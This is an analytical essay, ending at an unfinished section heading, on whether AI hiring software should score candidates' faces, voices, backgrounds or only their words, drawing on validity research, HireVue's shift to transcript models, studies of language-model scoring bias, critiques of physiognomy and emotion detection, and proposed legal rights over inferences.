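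The researchers say they do not advocate using the method in hiring. They call it statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by the average for people who share some visible feature. An employer could adjust the software to select equal shares of each race and sex, but among white men, for example, it would still reject those whose faces received the wrong scores. People who had worked hard to become more organised might get no credit for it, because their faces would look the same. Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton that such tools risk overlooking personal growth and discouraging it.

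### What the pay gaps measure

The gaps are small compared with the spread of pay. Men in the sample earned $155,388 on average in their first job, and the middle half earned between $89,009 and $178,774. If pay follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an 8.4% gap between the top and bottom fifths of photo scores implies a correlation of about 0.06 between score and pay, which would explain about 0.3% of the variation in pay. A man picked at random from the top fifth would earn more than one picked at random from the bottom fifth about 54% of the time.

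The draft also makes the photo scores look like a stronger predictor of pay than attractiveness, when the two are close. It compares the 4.3% gap for men, which is between the top and bottom fifths of scores, with a 1.4% gain in pay for each standard deviation of attractiveness. On a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the equivalent gap for attractiveness is about 3.9%. The 2026 version says the two have comparable predictive power, which seems right.

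A more serious problem is that the pay figures are estimates. Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, bases them on a person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two product managers with the same experience at the same company in the same city will get about the same estimate, even if one is much better at the job. The study therefore shows that certain faces go with certain kinds of job, but not that people with those faces do their jobs better.

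Employers had usually seen these people's faces before hiring them. If recruiters prefer a certain look, people with that look will get better jobs, and a model that learns from those jobs will repeat the preference. The researchers adjusted for attractiveness, but not for how trustworthy or dominant a face looks. They mention others' reactions as one way faces and personality could become linked. For example, people may expect someone with a babyish face to be warm and submissive, and the person may become that way.

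A defender could reply that other people's reactions also affect job performance. For example, a salesperson may sell more because customers trust their face. That may be true of some jobs, but testing it would require sales figures rather than estimated pay. The data on how long people stayed with their first employer are better evidence, because they come from the dates on people's profiles. Replacing staff is expensive, so a signal that predicts who will stay has some value. But people also stay longer where managers like them, and staying longer doesn't necessarily mean they do good work.

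Many of the photos were probably taken after the graduates started the jobs whose pay the photos are supposed to predict. The average graduate finished the degree at 30, but software estimated the average age of the men in the photos at 34. Someone with a well-paid job can afford a better portrait. For 273 graduates of leading schools, the researchers also had a black-and-white picture from the school's photo directory, taken about eight years earlier on average, and the two pictures gave closely matching scores. This makes it less likely that a good photographer explains the result, but an employer would still want a test that uses only photos taken before the job.

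### From a photograph to job performance

The scores come from a method that Kachur, Osin and colleagues developed in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020). Some of the researchers worked for private companies, including one called AIPictor. They recruited volunteers through social media, and the final data covered 12,447 Russian-speaking adults who had answered a 75-item personality questionnaire and uploaded pictures of themselves. The team asked for neutral expressions and no make-up, converted the pictures to greyscale, and cropped them to the face. One network reduced each face to 128 numbers, and a second predicted the questionnaire scores from those numbers. Guenzel and colleagues used a later version trained on 128,453 people.

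Even the cropped pictures showed more than the shape of the face. Kachur and colleagues point out that people choose which pictures to share, and that the angle, lighting, hairstyle and picture quality may all reflect their personality. They could not separate these choices from the face itself.

In a test on 1,245 people not used in training, the correlations between predicted and self-reported traits ranged from 0.14, for openness in women, to 0.36, for conscientiousness in men. At the average correlation of 0.243, the network can tell which of two random people scores higher on a trait 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kachur and colleagues compare this with earlier research on human judges, in which strangers' ratings correlated with self-reports at −0.01 to 0.29, and ratings by relatives or colleagues at 0.30 to 0.49. The network therefore did about as well as the more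 accurate strangers, and its developers concede that it "can hardly replace traditional personality measures".

Photo scoring seems to do somewhat worse on business students. In slides about their study, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues compare the photo scores with survey results for 544 men and 380 women from MBA programmes. The correlations averaged 0.166 for the men and 0.186 for the women.

The five predicted traits also overlap more than the self-reported ones, so an employer who buys all five scores gets fewer than five separate pieces of information. In women's questionnaires, conscientiousness and neuroticism correlated at −0.51, but in the network's predictions they correlated at −0.77. Agreeable men tended to report more openness, but the network predicted less openness for men it scored as agreeable. Kachur and colleagues suggest that consistent differences in picture quality could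 explain some of the extra overlap.

To predict performance by way of personality, a photo score has to get through two weak links. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.25 with a trait, and the trait has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance. The second figure is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If the trait is the only path from the score to performance, the correlations multiply:

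0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05

Squaring 0.05 gives 0.0025, so the score explains 0.25% of the variation in performance. An employer that picks the higher-scoring of two random applicants will get the better performer just under 52% of the time.

The real correlation could be higher if the score also predicts through paths other than the trait. If a company measured 0.15, 0.05 would come through the trait and the other 0.10 through something else, such as family wealth or managers' reactions to a face. Someone who cares only about prediction would welcome the extra 0.10, but two-thirds of the correlation for a score labelled "conscientiousness" would then come from something other than conscientiousness.

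A photo score that has a correlation of only 0.05 with job performance can still be worth money to an employer. Kachur and colleagues note that the practical value of a selection method grows with the number of decisions and the size of the applicant pool. Suppose a company hires the 10% of applicants with the highest photo scores, and an employee one standard deviation better than average is worth an extra $20,000 a year. The scores of those hired will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so their performance will average about 0.09 standard deviations above the mean, which is worth roughly $1,750 a year each. A company that hires 1,000 people this way gains about $1.75 million a year from pictures that cost almost nothing to process.

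Few companies would hire on photographs alone, however. If this one already uses a structured interview whose scores have a correlation of 0.40 with performance, and the photo scores are unrelated to the interview scores, the best combination of the two has a correlation of

√(0.40² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.403

Adding the photo now gains the employer about $110 per hire instead of $1,750. A defender of predictive signals should therefore judge a signal by what it adds to the information an employer already has, and a weak signal will often add almost nothing.

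A correlation this small is also hard to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level, an employer would need performance records for about 3,100 hires, ideally people it chose without looking at the score. A vendor could pool records from many customers, but the case for using the signal depends on it holding in new data, and most employers could never find out whether it does.

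### Whether human interviewers use the same signals

Gray, the Retorio customer, compared people with the software by asking, "are we a better or worse judge of character?" Experiments on human raters can at least show whether people respond to the same cues as the software.

Retorio's reply holds up fairly well for clothing, since software that gave extra points for a suit would be doing what many people already do. Cook and colleagues cite research in which formally dressed applicants got hiring recommendations 97% of the time and informally dressed ones 14% of the time.

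The evidence on backgrounds is more mixed. In Cook and colleagues' own experiment with still photographs, participants rated people in front of a bookcase as more trustworthy and more competent than people in front of a living room. The gap in trustworthiness was a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale (4.63 against 4.38), while smiling added almost 1.4 points. For women's faces, the trustworthiness gap between the two backgrounds was not significant, so the men's faces seem to have produced most of the difference.

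These were photographs, though, and backgrounds have mostly made no difference to ratings of complete interviews, including those that Roulin and colleagues studied. In one video experiment that Cook and colleagues mention, the background changed neither hiring recommendations nor the Big Five traits that raters inferred. If these results are right, a bookshelf that substantially changes a software personality score wouldn't normally have that effect on a person who had listened to the answers.

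A background that reveals something about a candidate's identity can affect how people judge the candidate. Basch, Roulin and colleagues (2024), in *How different backgrounds in video interviews can bias evaluations of applicants*, showed 222 participants in Germany an applicant with signs of Islam in the background, signs of homosexuality, or a neutral background. The signs of Islam lowered ratings of the applicant's competence but did not affect ratings of the applicant's warmth or of the interview itself. The signs of homosexuality had no effect on average.

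The averages hid differences between raters. People with a negative attitude to homosexuality rated the gay applicant lower, and people with a non-Muslim religious orientation rated the Muslim applicant lower. This supports the complaint that human judgement is inconsistent, since the same applicant would do better or worse depending on who watched the recording. It also means that one interviewer may treat a candidate unfairly and the next may treat them fairly, whereas a quirk in a widely used model could count against the same person at every company that buys it.

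Software can also be consistently wrong. When Schellmann tested a phone-interview product called Curious Thing, she answered every question by reading aloud from a German Wikipedia article. The system gave her 6 out of 9 for competence in English, and gave her the same score when she repeated the interview.

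## The case for scoring only what candidates say about the job

The software that scored Schellmann's English while she read German aloud was consistent, but it wasn't measuring her English. Assessment psychologists, who design and check tests for schools and employers, want to rule out this kind of failure before anyone uses a score. They think an employer should first establish which qualities a job requires, then show that the score measures one of them. A correlation between the score and later job performance is welcome, but it doesn't show what the score measures.

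People who want hiring systems to score only what candidates say about the job have practical reasons. Suppose a chain of shops has two scores that each correlate at 0.2 with its staff's sales. One comes from a test of product knowledge and the other from a neural network that processes the whole interview video. If the chain starts selling online, its managers can sensibly guess whether product knowledge will still matter. They can't do the same for the video score until they have new sales figures, and they can't use it to tell a rejected candidate what to work on.

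Under this position, an employer can still score a voice or a smile if the job calls for it. A hotel might establish that its receptionists need to sound welcoming, and then check that its software measures that. For most jobs, though, employers would score only the words, because those are the candidate's answer to a question about the work.

### Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity

Psychologists collect several kinds of evidence about what a score measures. Take software that scores teamwork.

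Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same quality. For example, candidates whose teamwork is rated highly by trained interviewers should also get high teamwork scores from the software.

A score has discriminant validity when it is distinct from measures of other qualities. A teamwork score, for example, should correlate only weakly with a numeracy test. If it correlates at 0.6 with both the interviewers' teamwork ratings and the numeracy test, the software may be measuring general ability, and "teamwork" is the wrong name for the score.

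Criterion validity is how well a score correlates with an outcome that matters. For example, if a teamwork score has criterion validity, candidates who score higher should later get better reviews from the people they work with.

A bookshelf in a candidate's background can have criterion validity, meaning that it helps predict who will be a good hire, without measuring any quality the job requires. For the employer with 1,000 candidates, the correlation between a visible shelf and being a good hire is about 0.08. Someone who cares only about prediction could use that, but an assessment psychologist would ask what quality the shelf indicates and reject it on learning that it was family wealth.

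### Models trained on impressions and on self-descriptions

Vendors sold automated video interviews for years before researchers published much evidence of this kind. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) sought such evidence for the Big Five personality traits, using 1,073 mock interviews from one sample of online crowd workers and two of American students. Most interviewees filled in a personality questionnaire, and three to seven trained raters watched each recording and judged the same traits. Software measured the interviewees' words, the sound of their voices, and their head and facial muscle movements. The researchers then trained separate models to predict the questionnaire scores and the raters' judgements.

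On interviews held back from training, the models' predictions correlated on average at 0.40 with the raters' judgements but only 0.12 with the questionnaires. For self-reported conscientiousness, which predicts performance in a wide range of jobs, the correlation was 0.01. The models trained on raters' judgements also kept much of their validity on interviews with different questions.

The evidence that the scores measured distinct traits (discriminant validity) was weaker. In the sample whose questions were designed to bring out the Big Five, scores for different traits correlated with each other about as strongly as each score correlated with raters' judgement of the same trait.

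According to SIOP, the American professional body for work psychologists, words carried the most weight in most of the models trained on raters' judgements. It reports that people scored as more extraverted if they spoke louder and faster and smiled more, more agreeable if they talked about helping others, and more conscientious if they used longer words and said "OK" and "yes" less often. Most of these cues make sense, although long words seem better evidence of vocabulary than of reliability.

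*Beyond traditional interviews* reports a similar contrast from a larger single sample. For *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), 710 people answered eight questions designed to bring out extraversion and conscientiousness. The researchers again trained models on words, faces and voices, and reported R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a model explains:

| What the model predicted | R² | Roughly equivalent correlation |
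|---|---|---|
| Observers' ratings of the two traits | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Self-reports of the two traits | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Observers' ratings of interview performance | 0.44 | 0.66 |

The models did better on a trait when the question was relevant to it, which supports the psychologists' advice to design questions around the quality an employer wants to measure. Scores were only somewhat stable over seven months and fell short of the usual standard for hiring tests. The researchers also recorded the interviewees' attractiveness and details such as professional attire and audio quality. They checked for bias by age, gender and attractiveness, and found that the models often widened the differences between men and women, in favour of women.

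A model can amplify the bias in raters' scores without adding any new bias. Suppose raters score women 0.2 standard deviations above men on average, and the model can tell men from women by the pitch of their voices. The trained model will reproduce the full gap. But if its R² is 0.44, its scores will have only about two-thirds of the spread of the raters' scores (√0.44 ≈ 0.66), so the same gap equals about 0.3 standard deviations of the model's scores. An employer that picks the top-ranked candidates will therefore pick a larger share of women than the raters would have.

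### What a good copy of an impression is worth

Models understandably learn observers' impressions best, since both the models and the observers have only the recording, while people who describe themselves draw on years of experience outside it. But the observers also saw each person's room and clothes, so the models may have learned their biases too.

Whether that matters depends on how accurate the impressions are. In Hickman and colleagues' data, observers' ratings had an average correlation with self-reports of 0.33 for extraversion, but only 0.09 for conscientiousness. Either people describe their own conscientiousness badly, or strangers can't detect it in a few minutes of video, or both.

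The students' academic results offer a rough check. In the two student samples, high-school grades correlated at 0.22 and 0.25 with self-ratings of conscientiousness, but only at 0.09 and 0.10 with observers' ratings. Scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admission test, showed the reverse pattern, correlating at −0.01 and 0.06 with self-ratings and at 0.17 and 0.19 with observers' ratings. Good grades take years of steady work, while the verbal SAT tests reading and vocabulary in a few hours. The observers may therefore have mistaken articulate students for conscientious ones. College grades fit this explanation less well, since their correlations with observers' ratings were about as strong as those with self-ratings, or stronger.

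If a job needs someone who will check every invoice, a conscientiousness score that rises when candidates use long words will lead the employer to choose the wrong people, even if the score agrees closely with observers' ratings. Other employers may be just as happy with an articulate candidate as with a conscientious one. None of these studies of personality scores tested job performance, which could have shown whether the scores pick out people who do the job well.

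### What face and voice add to the words

Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, tested whether voice and facial behaviour help predict cognitive ability beyond what candidates say. In two samples of mock interviews, words predicted cognitive ability best, and neither voice nor facial behaviour improved the prediction. Hickman and his colleagues concluded that only words should be used to assess it.

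A signal can predict well alone and still add nothing. Suppose a score based on words has a correlation of 0.40 with job performance, a smile score has one of 0.20, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.50. The best combination of the two then explains

(0.40² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) = 0.16

of the variation in performance. The words alone explain 0.40², which is also 0.16. All of the smile's predictive power comes from its overlap with the words, so the employer gains nothing by measuring it.

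The result for cognitive ability may not carry over to other qualities. Loudness and smiling, for instance, did help to predict observers' ratings of extraversion. Even for cognitive ability, some researchers share the psychologists' concern with what a score measures but would not restrict scoring to words. *Better job application systems* (2025) proposes using behavioural cues that are hard to fake, together with validated labels, and demonstrates a prototype that assesses general mental ability from video interviews.

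The same research by Hickman, Tay and Woo also shows that analyzing only words doesn't guarantee that a score measures just the intended quality. Their models trained on observers' ratings of intellect had higher convergent and criterion validity than the observers' own ratings, probably in part because software applies its weighting more consistently. But there was limited evidence that the models' scores were distinct from measures of other qualities.

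### HireVue's move from faces to transcripts

In November 2019 EPIC, an American privacy group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score and language the rest. EPIC accused HireVue of deceiving people by denying that it used facial recognition while it analysed their expressions and facial movements. It also called the use of secret, unproven algorithms unfair, because candidates could not see their scores or effectively challenge them.

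On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, wrote in *Industry leadership* that language models had improved so much that non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. For most jobs, she wrote, visual analysis correlated far less with performance than other parts of the assessment did. She told SHRM that words and facial movements usually "align closely", the kind of overlap that made the smile worthless in the calculation above. She also said that facial movements had correlated with performance in some customer-facing roles.

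The company's chief executive, Kevin Parker, gave another reason when he told SHRM that the visual part was contributing less and less, until "it wasn't worth the concern it was causing people".

The change took time. In February 2021, pauses and tone of voice were still small factors in the scores, according to SHRM. In June, Fortune (2021) reported that HireVue had "begun phasing out" the face-scanning tool, which suggests that some older assessments still used it. By March 2022, HireVue (2022) stated in a summary that its AI tools assessed no visual or audio aspects of an interview.

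HireVue's experience is good evidence that a large vendor can sell video interviews without scoring the video. It is weaker evidence for the psychologists' principle, because the reasons the company gave in 2021 were mostly about prediction and public reaction. An employer following the same reasoning would bring back facial analysis if a better model made it predictive again.

### How well the transcript models work

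*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on HireVue's text-only models. Four of the five researchers worked for HireVue. They used real job applicants' answers to build models for 15 competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving. Thirty trained evaluators rated the answers, with at least two rating each one, on scales that describe novice, intermediate and expert behaviour. The evaluators watched the recordings but were told to judge only the content, and the models received only the transcripts. If an evaluator still favoured candidates with bookshelves behind them, a model could learn that preference only if those candidates also chose different words.

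| Type of evidence | Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Model's score and evaluators' rating for the same competency | 0.66 |
| Discriminant | Model's scores for two different competencies | 0.58 |
| Retest | Scores for the same competency in two interviews, about six weeks apart on average | 0.72 |
| Criterion | Model's score and a measure of job performance | 0.24 |

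The correlation of 0.24 between score and job performance comes from 1,124 people at five organisations. At a healthcare call centre, for example, the performance measure was customers' satisfaction after speaking to an employee, and at a manufacturer it was a supervisor's rating after three months. The score explains about 6% of the variation in performance, and an employer that picks the higher-scoring of two random people will get the better performer about 58% of the time.

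Liff and colleagues compare this with an average of 0.32, from a review of 105 results, for structured interviews. In these, an interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. The software seems somewhat less accurate than a good human interviewer, though it is much cheaper. Nobody scored the same candidates both ways, so differences between the jobs or organisations could explain part of the gap. The researchers also didn't test whether adding the face or voice would have improved the models.

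The researchers' employer sells these assessments. Outsiders can't fully repeat the work because the interview questions and transcripts are proprietary, but the researchers offer the anonymised inputs and performance data on request. They also report results unfavourable to the product, including the 0.58.

That figure is high for scores that should measure different qualities. Problem-solving scores correlate almost as strongly with scores for, say, composure as with trained evaluators' ratings of problem solving. Communication scores correlated with scores for other competencies at an average of 0.74, significantly higher than their correlation with evaluators' ratings of communication. If an assessment covers five competencies and every pair correlates at 0.58, a single dimension accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in all five.

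Some of the overlap is reasonable. The list included both dependability and following safety rules, and dependable people may also tend to follow those rules. But the design of the models probably added to the overlap. All 15 used features from one language model that the team had first trained to predict ratings of communication, and evaluators rated communication alongside the target competency for every answer. The researchers conclude that the measurement method probably had a strong effect on all the scores.

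Human interviewers have the same problem. In one earlier study that Liff and colleagues describe, ratings of the same quality in two interviews agreed less than ratings of different qualities did. So the 0.58 is no reason to prefer a human interviewer, but it does mean that the scores support a general claim, that a candidate answers questions about work well, much better than they support 15 separate claims. HireVue also invites customers to give some competencies, such as teamwork, more weight than others, but this matters less the more the scores overlap.

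HireVue has since changed the design. Its 2025 statement describes 19 language models, each fine-tuned to one competency. Liff and colleagues had suggested testing this approach as a way to make the scores more distinct.

### Incidental signals in a transcript

Removing video and audio doesn't remove every incidental signal. Liff and colleagues note that word use can reveal a person's age, gender, ethnicity and education. An answer may also mention a mosque, a boarding school or three children. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, told SHRM in 2021 that word choice and word complexity have no credible causal link with success at work, and that software couldn't yet grasp the nuances of an answer. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a model that interprets an answer more accurately can still score it on style.

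Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested one feature of style, hedging. They wrote good answers to 100 interview questions, had GPT-4o produce hedged versions with phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps", and checked that the content had stayed the same. Seven language models scored both versions on a five-point scale. The hedged answers averaged 2.610, about 20% lower than the confident ones, which averaged 3.276. Hedging also made the models less likely to recommend that a candidate advance.

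A recruiter would not have learned this from the models' written reasons. The most common criticism was a lack of detail, which appeared in 60 of 66 assessments of hedged interviews and 53 of 66 of confident ones, although both sets of answers contained the same information.

Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging as a possible route to sex discrimination because earlier research found that women in job interviews used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32. That difference is small, about 4.4 hedges against 4.1 in a 200-word answer. The experiment's 0.67-point gap was between answers with and without added hedging, so the average woman would lose far less than that relative to the average man. A candidate of either sex who hedges constantly could lose the full 0.67 points.

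Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, studied real answers instead of rewritten ones. They collected video interviews from 100 job-seekers in India and 100 in Britain and Ireland, replaced names and places in the transcripts with placeholders, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score them. Both models, since overtaken by newer ones, rated the Indian candidates lower on hireability. The gap was 0.44 points on a five-point scale after the researchers allowed for vocabulary, sentence length, readability, hedging and assertive language. They found no robust effect on the scores when they put names back into the Indian transcripts to suggest different genders, castes and regions.

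It's hard to say how much of the 0.44 is bias. All the Indian candidates were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. Nobody independently rated the quality of the answers, so the British candidates' answers may have been better. The speech-recognition software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents, although a check of 30% of the transcripts found that most errors involved names.

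Hedging didn't predict the scores in these interviews. This doesn't contradict Kharchenko and colleagues, because they added hedges deliberately, while the natural differences in hedging between these speakers may have been too small to affect the scores. Similarly, a bookshelf can have a large effect in an experiment but a small one across real candidates if few of them have one in view.

The assessment psychologists reply that their standard applies to words as well. An employer that wants confident salespeople can define confidence as a requirement, score it under that name, and check the scores against sales. An employer hiring laboratory technicians has no such reason to mark candidates down for saying "I think", and should test whether its software does. Both systems in these experiments were prompted general-purpose models, without the trained evaluators and detailed rating scales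 behind HireVue's models. Those safeguards may reduce the influence of style, but the high correlations with communication scores suggest that they don't eliminate it.

Transcripts are also easier to check than video. Anyone can delete the hedges from an answer and score it again, but it is harder to change a voice or a room without changing anything else. Hirevue says its software can identify the sentences and phrases that most influenced a score. A recruiter can then judge whether they have anything to do with the job.

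## The case against inferring character from appearance at all

A hotel can hear how welcoming an applicant sounds in a recording, and some critics accept scoring that. They object when the software then rates her as an agreeable person, because it is inferring what she is like in general from one recording. They make the same objection when the software infers her character from her face or the room behind her.

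Critics of inferring character from appearance make three arguments. The scientific argument is that appearance reveals little about character, and that impressive results suggesting otherwise usually have another explanation. The argument from respect is that employers owe candidates judgements that the candidates could have foreseen and can dispute. The argument from scale is that a rule that does little harm at one company can shut someone out of work when many companies apply it. Each argument can succeed even if the other two fail, and they call for different remedies.

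### Physiognomy, old and new

Physiognomy is the practice of judging character from outward appearance. Phrenology, its best-known branch, relied on the shape of the skull. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, note that historians often trace organised physiognomy to Johann Kaspar Lavater, an eighteenth-century Swiss theologian who collected and classified facial features. By the nineteenth century, people in Britain were also applying it to clothing, gesture and decoration.

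Promoters of phrenology thought it useful for hiring. In 1852 Horace Greeley, an American newspaper editor, argued that railways would have fewer accidents if they used it to choose their trainmen. Lorenzo Fowler, a leading American phrenologist, recommended it for picking servants, and said that people had often asked him to assess slaves on the market. Stark and Hutson see the same ambition in Inclusive.hr, a company that claimed to judge how "adventurous" or "cultured" a candidate was from a thirty-second recording of their face and voice. They want lawmakers to abolish such systems.

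The history is a good reason for suspicion, but it can't show that a modern system fails. Stark and Hutson also claim that these technologies predict no better than "random number generators", which is too strong. Kachur and colleagues' network picked the higher scorer of two people on a personality trait 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Critics who argue on scientific grounds have to explain where the extra eight points come from.

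Critics usually attribute apparent links between faces and character to how people present themselves and how the picture was taken. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov (2017) criticised two papers that claimed to predict criminality from faces with deep learning. Such a result could arise without any link between faces and crime. If the pictures of convicted people come from police files and the others from company websites, a network can separate the two groups by collars, smiles and lighting, much as the pneumonia detector learned to recognise hospitals. Stark and Hutson quote the essay's warning about the "laundering" of human prejudice, by which an algorithm makes a bias look like an objective finding.

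Experiments on human judges suggest how much presentation matters. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed strangers' wealth from photographs. They were right about 57% of the time with pictures from dating websites, but only 51.5% of the time with pictures taken under standardised conditions. Chance is 50%, so nearly four-fifths of their advantage disappeared when the people pictured could not choose their pose, clothes and setting. In similar research on sexual orientation, guesses about men were only 52% accurate when the men's friends had posted the pictures.

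People were guessing wealth, which is not a personality trait, so the same fraction may not apply to software that scores conscientiousness. But a video interview is closer to the dating website than to the standardised photograph, since candidates choose their own clothes, room and camera angle. Wealth is also the confounder in the example of the employer with 1,000 candidates. If a home recording makes wealth easier to guess, a model can use wealth in its scores without anyone intending it to.

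A defender of these systems can accept all this and still argue that grooming is real evidence about candidates, since organised people may be more likely to iron their shirts and check the camera angle. This seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks the correlations are worthless, but it doesn't show that software can see character in a face. It also means the employer is buying a score that depends partly on grooming. That score will fall when a candidate has no iron, even if the candidate is just as organised.

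### Whether prediction can do without a theory

Birhane and Andrews (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience and its ethical repercussions*, use the return of physiognomy as a case study of what they call machine learning's pseudoscience problem. They argue that the scientific and ethical failings of such work often have the same causes, and that the same measures can often fix both. That may be true of careless research, but a careful developer could repair the science, with standardised video and years of performance data, and still leave candidates with no idea how the system judged them.

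Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning always needs some concepts or theory to get started. The case for using any signal that predicts assumes that it can find patterns without a theory. Hiring software, for example, is trained only after somebody has decided that people have five traits, that strangers' ratings measure them, and that a minute of video is enough to show them. High accuracy doesn't show that those decisions were right, because the developer calculates it using the same ratings.

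An employer that predicts sales directly from video, without first inferring character traits, avoids most of this criticism. It still has to decide that sales are the right measure of a good employee.

### Facial movements and emotion

Some products try to detect emotions, either instead of traits or as a step towards inferring traits. For example, a product might classify a frown as boredom and treat boredom as a sign of low conscientiousness. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues published a large review of the evidence that faces reveal emotions, and concluded that facial movements are unreliable signals of what someone feels. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) mentions companies that were testing software to track applicants' faces in interviews. According to Barrett and her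 co-authors, such software may detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning.

For a frown to reveal boredom, bored people must usually frown, and people who frown must usually be bored. Suppose 20 out of 100 candidates are bored and 30% of them frown, which makes 6 people. Of the other 80, 15% frown because they are concentrating, which makes 12. Software that detects every frown perfectly and labels it boredom will be wrong about 12 of the 18 people it flags, and will miss 14 of the 20 who really are bored. A better camera wouldn't help. (All these figures are invented.)

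Later work by Barrett's group suggests that both conditions often fail. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a study in which the group analysed the faces of famous actors portraying emotions. The actors used a variety of faces for the same emotion, and similar faces did not reliably go with one emotion. Although actors are performing, they are skilled at making feelings visible, so an ordinary candidate's face is unlikely to be clearer.

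Other emotion researchers disagree with Barrett. After she made a similar case in a newspaper some years before the review, Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, co-wrote a reply accusing her of trying to undermine good evidence that people everywhere interpret facial expressions in the same way. This dispute matters less for hiring than it may seem, because people in every country could see a frown as boredom and all be wrong about the person frowning. Even a correct reading would only give the candidate's mood during an interview, when many usually calm people are nervous. The European Union now bans most inference of emotions at work.

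### Inferences a candidate can foresee and dispute

Even if a vendor proves that candidates with a visible bookshelf do slightly better work, a candidate without one can still complain that nobody told her it would count and that she has no way to challenge the conclusion. Her complaint is about how the employer treated her, so proving the correlation doesn't resolve it.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) turn this complaint into a legal proposal. They think many worries about algorithms are really about inferences that people can't predict, understand or refute. European data protection law gives people some control over the data a company collects, but much less over what the company infers from it. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right covering "high-risk inferences", which either invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify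 but feed into important decisions. A conscientiousness score from an interview would qualify because it helps decide who gets a job and nobody can verify it as they could a driving licence.

Before using such scores at scale, the employer would have to justify three things:

- The data. Why is it acceptable to draw conclusions from the inside of someone's home?
- The inference. Why is conscientiousness relevant to this job, and why is it acceptable to select people on it?
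- The method. Are the data and the statistics accurate and reliable?

Even the best validation study answers only the last of these. Wachter and Mittelstadt also argue that a practice isn't justified just because people have come to expect it. That undercuts Retorio's defence that its software takes the same things into account as a normal job interview.

After the decision, a candidate could challenge the inference and add information. If the software had wrongly recorded that she had no driving licence, the employer would presumably correct it. If it had rated her as careless, she could explain that she had recorded the interview in a friend's untidy room. The employer would have to consider this but could still reject her, because Wachter and Mittelstadt leave the hiring decision with the employer. The right they propose is much weaker than a ban, since an employer with good answers to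 all three questions could go on scoring appearance.

Requiring employers to disclose the signals they score would make many of those signals useless. If an employer announces that shelves in the background raise a candidate's score, candidates will put one up. Announcing a test of how they handle an angry customer would lead them to practise that skill, which is what the employer wants. But disclosure doesn't help candidates whose scores depend on the shape of their faces, because they can't change it.

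### Groups that discrimination law does not cover

Wachter (2022) explains in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* why discrimination law often won't protect a candidate. Software sorts people into groups such as dog owners or video gamers, and into groups that no human could describe, such as those defined by a pattern of pixels. The law protects these people only if someone can link the group to a characteristic it already covers, such as sex or ethnicity. People without bookshelves, for example, are not a protected group. They may be poorer than average, but Wachter lists poor people among the groups the law doesn't currently protect.

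Discrimination law focuses particularly on characteristics people can't change. Wachter argues that software creates an artificial form of immutability. A candidate could easily put a shelf behind her, but if she doesn't know that it matters, she can't use it to improve her score, just as she couldn't change a trait she was born with. Wachter gives five sources of the problem: the criteria may be opaque; they may be vague; they may be unstable; people may not choose or even notice the behaviour that counts; and the groups into which software sorts people may not match any concept people use. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions* gives the example of job applicants who do worse because of their web browser.

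Wachter says good criteria are stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable. School grades come fairly close, because a teenager who wants to go to university knows years in advance what to work for. Wachter thinks AI makes these standards practically impossible to meet. That goes too far for hiring, because an employer can keep a model fixed, publish the skills it scores, and show which sentences in an answer raised or lowered the result. Her claim fits a network that processes whole video frames much better.

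Human interviewers judge opaquely too. An interviewer who dislikes a candidate's shirt won't say so and may not realise it, and the candidate has no way to contest a bad first impression. This is a strong reply to anyone who objects only to software, but a weaker one to someone who wants both software and interviewers to improve, since employers can also require interviewers to ask set questions and write down their reasons. A candidate who sees an interviewer frown at a gap in her career can also explain it on the spot, which she can't do when recording answers alone.

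A more philosophical reply is that inferences don't need separate permission. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses an "Inference Principle", on which anyone who waives the right to privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. If this is correct, candidates who submit a video have no privacy complaint about what the employer infers from it. But candidates often have to submit a video to be considered, so it's doubtful how much they have freely waived. Even if they have waived their privacy, they could still object that the inference is unfair because it is irrelevant to the job.

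### One model at many employers

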